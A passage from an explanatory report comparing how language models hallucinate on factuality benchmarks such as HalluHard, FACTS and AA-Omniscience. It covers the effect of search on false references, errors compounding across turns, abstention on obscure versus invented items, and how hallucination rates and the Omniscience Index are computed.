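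Models differ in how much they depend on search. On Google's FACTS tests, Claude 4.5 Opus did far worse from memory than with search, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 76.4% from memory and 83.8% with search, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. A product built on Opus would probably lose more accuracy than one built on Gemini if its search tool failed.

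#### What search fixes

Fan and colleagues also measured the two kinds of failure separately on the research questions:

| Model | False references, without search | False references, with search | Unsupported content, without search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |

Search removed about four-fifths of the false references for both models. Unsupported content fell by 65% for Opus but by only 30% for GPT-5.2, so more than half of GPT-5.2's claims still contained content that their source did not support. A reader who checks only whether the cited paper exists would miss most of these errors.

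GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopedias and similar pages. The models could not open PDFs directly from search results, and a model that has seen only a paper's abstract has to guess at the details. This may explain part of the difference in their results, and the test may favor a model that cites simpler sources, even if papers are better evidence.

HalluHard counts a true claim as a hallucination if the model cites the wrong paper for it, so its rates without search don't measure how many statements are false. Remembering which paper contains a detail is harder than remembering the detail itself. This helps explain why GPT-5's reasoning model averaged 64.8% on HalluHard when rates on LongFact can be as low as 1%. HalluHard's questions were also harder, since half of the research questions came from papers with 5 to 30 citations.

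The judge is reasonably accurate but not precise enough to settle small differences. On about 120 claims from ten research answers, its verdicts about content matched those of human raters 87.9% of the time, while the two human raters matched each other 92.5% of the time. Verdicts from SAFE, which reads only search snippets, matched the human ones 81.8% of the time.

#### Later turns

Hallucination rates rose over the three turns on the questions that required citations. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes, because each reply has the whole conversation as input. Between 3% and 20% of the false references in the first turn reappeared later, depending on the model.

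Repeated references probably explain only part of the increase. Follow-up questions tend to require more detail, which is harder to recall than a general answer. In coding, where conversations moved from building a whole program to fixing one part of it, the hallucination rate fell as the conversation went on. One could isolate the effect of earlier mistakes by correcting them in the conversation and then asking the same follow-up question.

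HalluHard also doesn't show how any training method affects conversations, because it compares finished models. A developer could measure this by running it on a model before and after factuality training. A model that made fewer mistakes in its first answer would have fewer to repeat, so training on single answers might also help later turns. But a model that had learned to leave out doubtful details might start supplying them when a user asked for them directly in a follow-up question.

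#### Obscure subjects and invented ones

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions. Some asked about real works by little-known artists or real research papers with fewer than 50 citations, and others used the same wording to ask about works and papers that don't exist. The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often about the real ones.

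The researchers suggest that a real but obscure item leaves some trace in the training data, which makes guessing seem worthwhile. If so, training a model to reject invented or unanswerable questions may not prepare it for obscure real ones. Tests with unanswerable questions could then make a model look more cautious than it would be in practice. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, for example, the share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-4B correctly refused rose from 53.9% to 96.5%, but the model still answered 28.9% of TriviaQA questions wrongly.

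Models also abstained much more often on these short questions than in HalluHard's long answers. In a long answer, a model can skip what it doesn't know and make related claims instead, and may never reach a point where "I don't know" would be a natural reply.

### How often models guess

AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, measures recall and guessing together. It has 6,000 expert-level questions on subjects including law, health, business and software engineering. Its hallucination rate is

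wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + abstentions)

Artificial Analysis's hallucination rate leaves right answers out of the denominator, so it measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not produce the right answer. OpenAI's hallucination rate on SimpleQA divides wrong answers by all questions. With Artificial Analysis's formula, the SimpleQA results above would give about 89% for GPT-5 (40 out of 45) and 33% for GPT-5 mini (26 out of 78), instead of 40% and 26%.

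In late 2026, models differed widely in how often they guessed wrongly on AA-Omniscience questions they couldn't answer. In October, Artificial Analysis reported rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*). In November, it reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*), which is lower than GPT-5.5's rate of about 86% but still more than half. Evidently, a model can make far fewer errors on its developer's own prompts and still guess often on questions chosen by someone else.

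The company's main score, the Omniscience Index, subtracts the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which is also how Wei and colleagues scored TruthRL. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above zero. A year later Gemini 4 Carbon led with 54. The figures marked "about" follow from the company's published ones:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Index | Hallucination rate |
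|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | about 5% | 54 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 48 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 22% | 46 | about 69% |

Fable 5.1 gave the most correct answers, but Carbon scored highest because it gave less than a quarter as many wrong answers as Fable. If a wrong answer did no more harm than an abstention, Fable would be the better choice.
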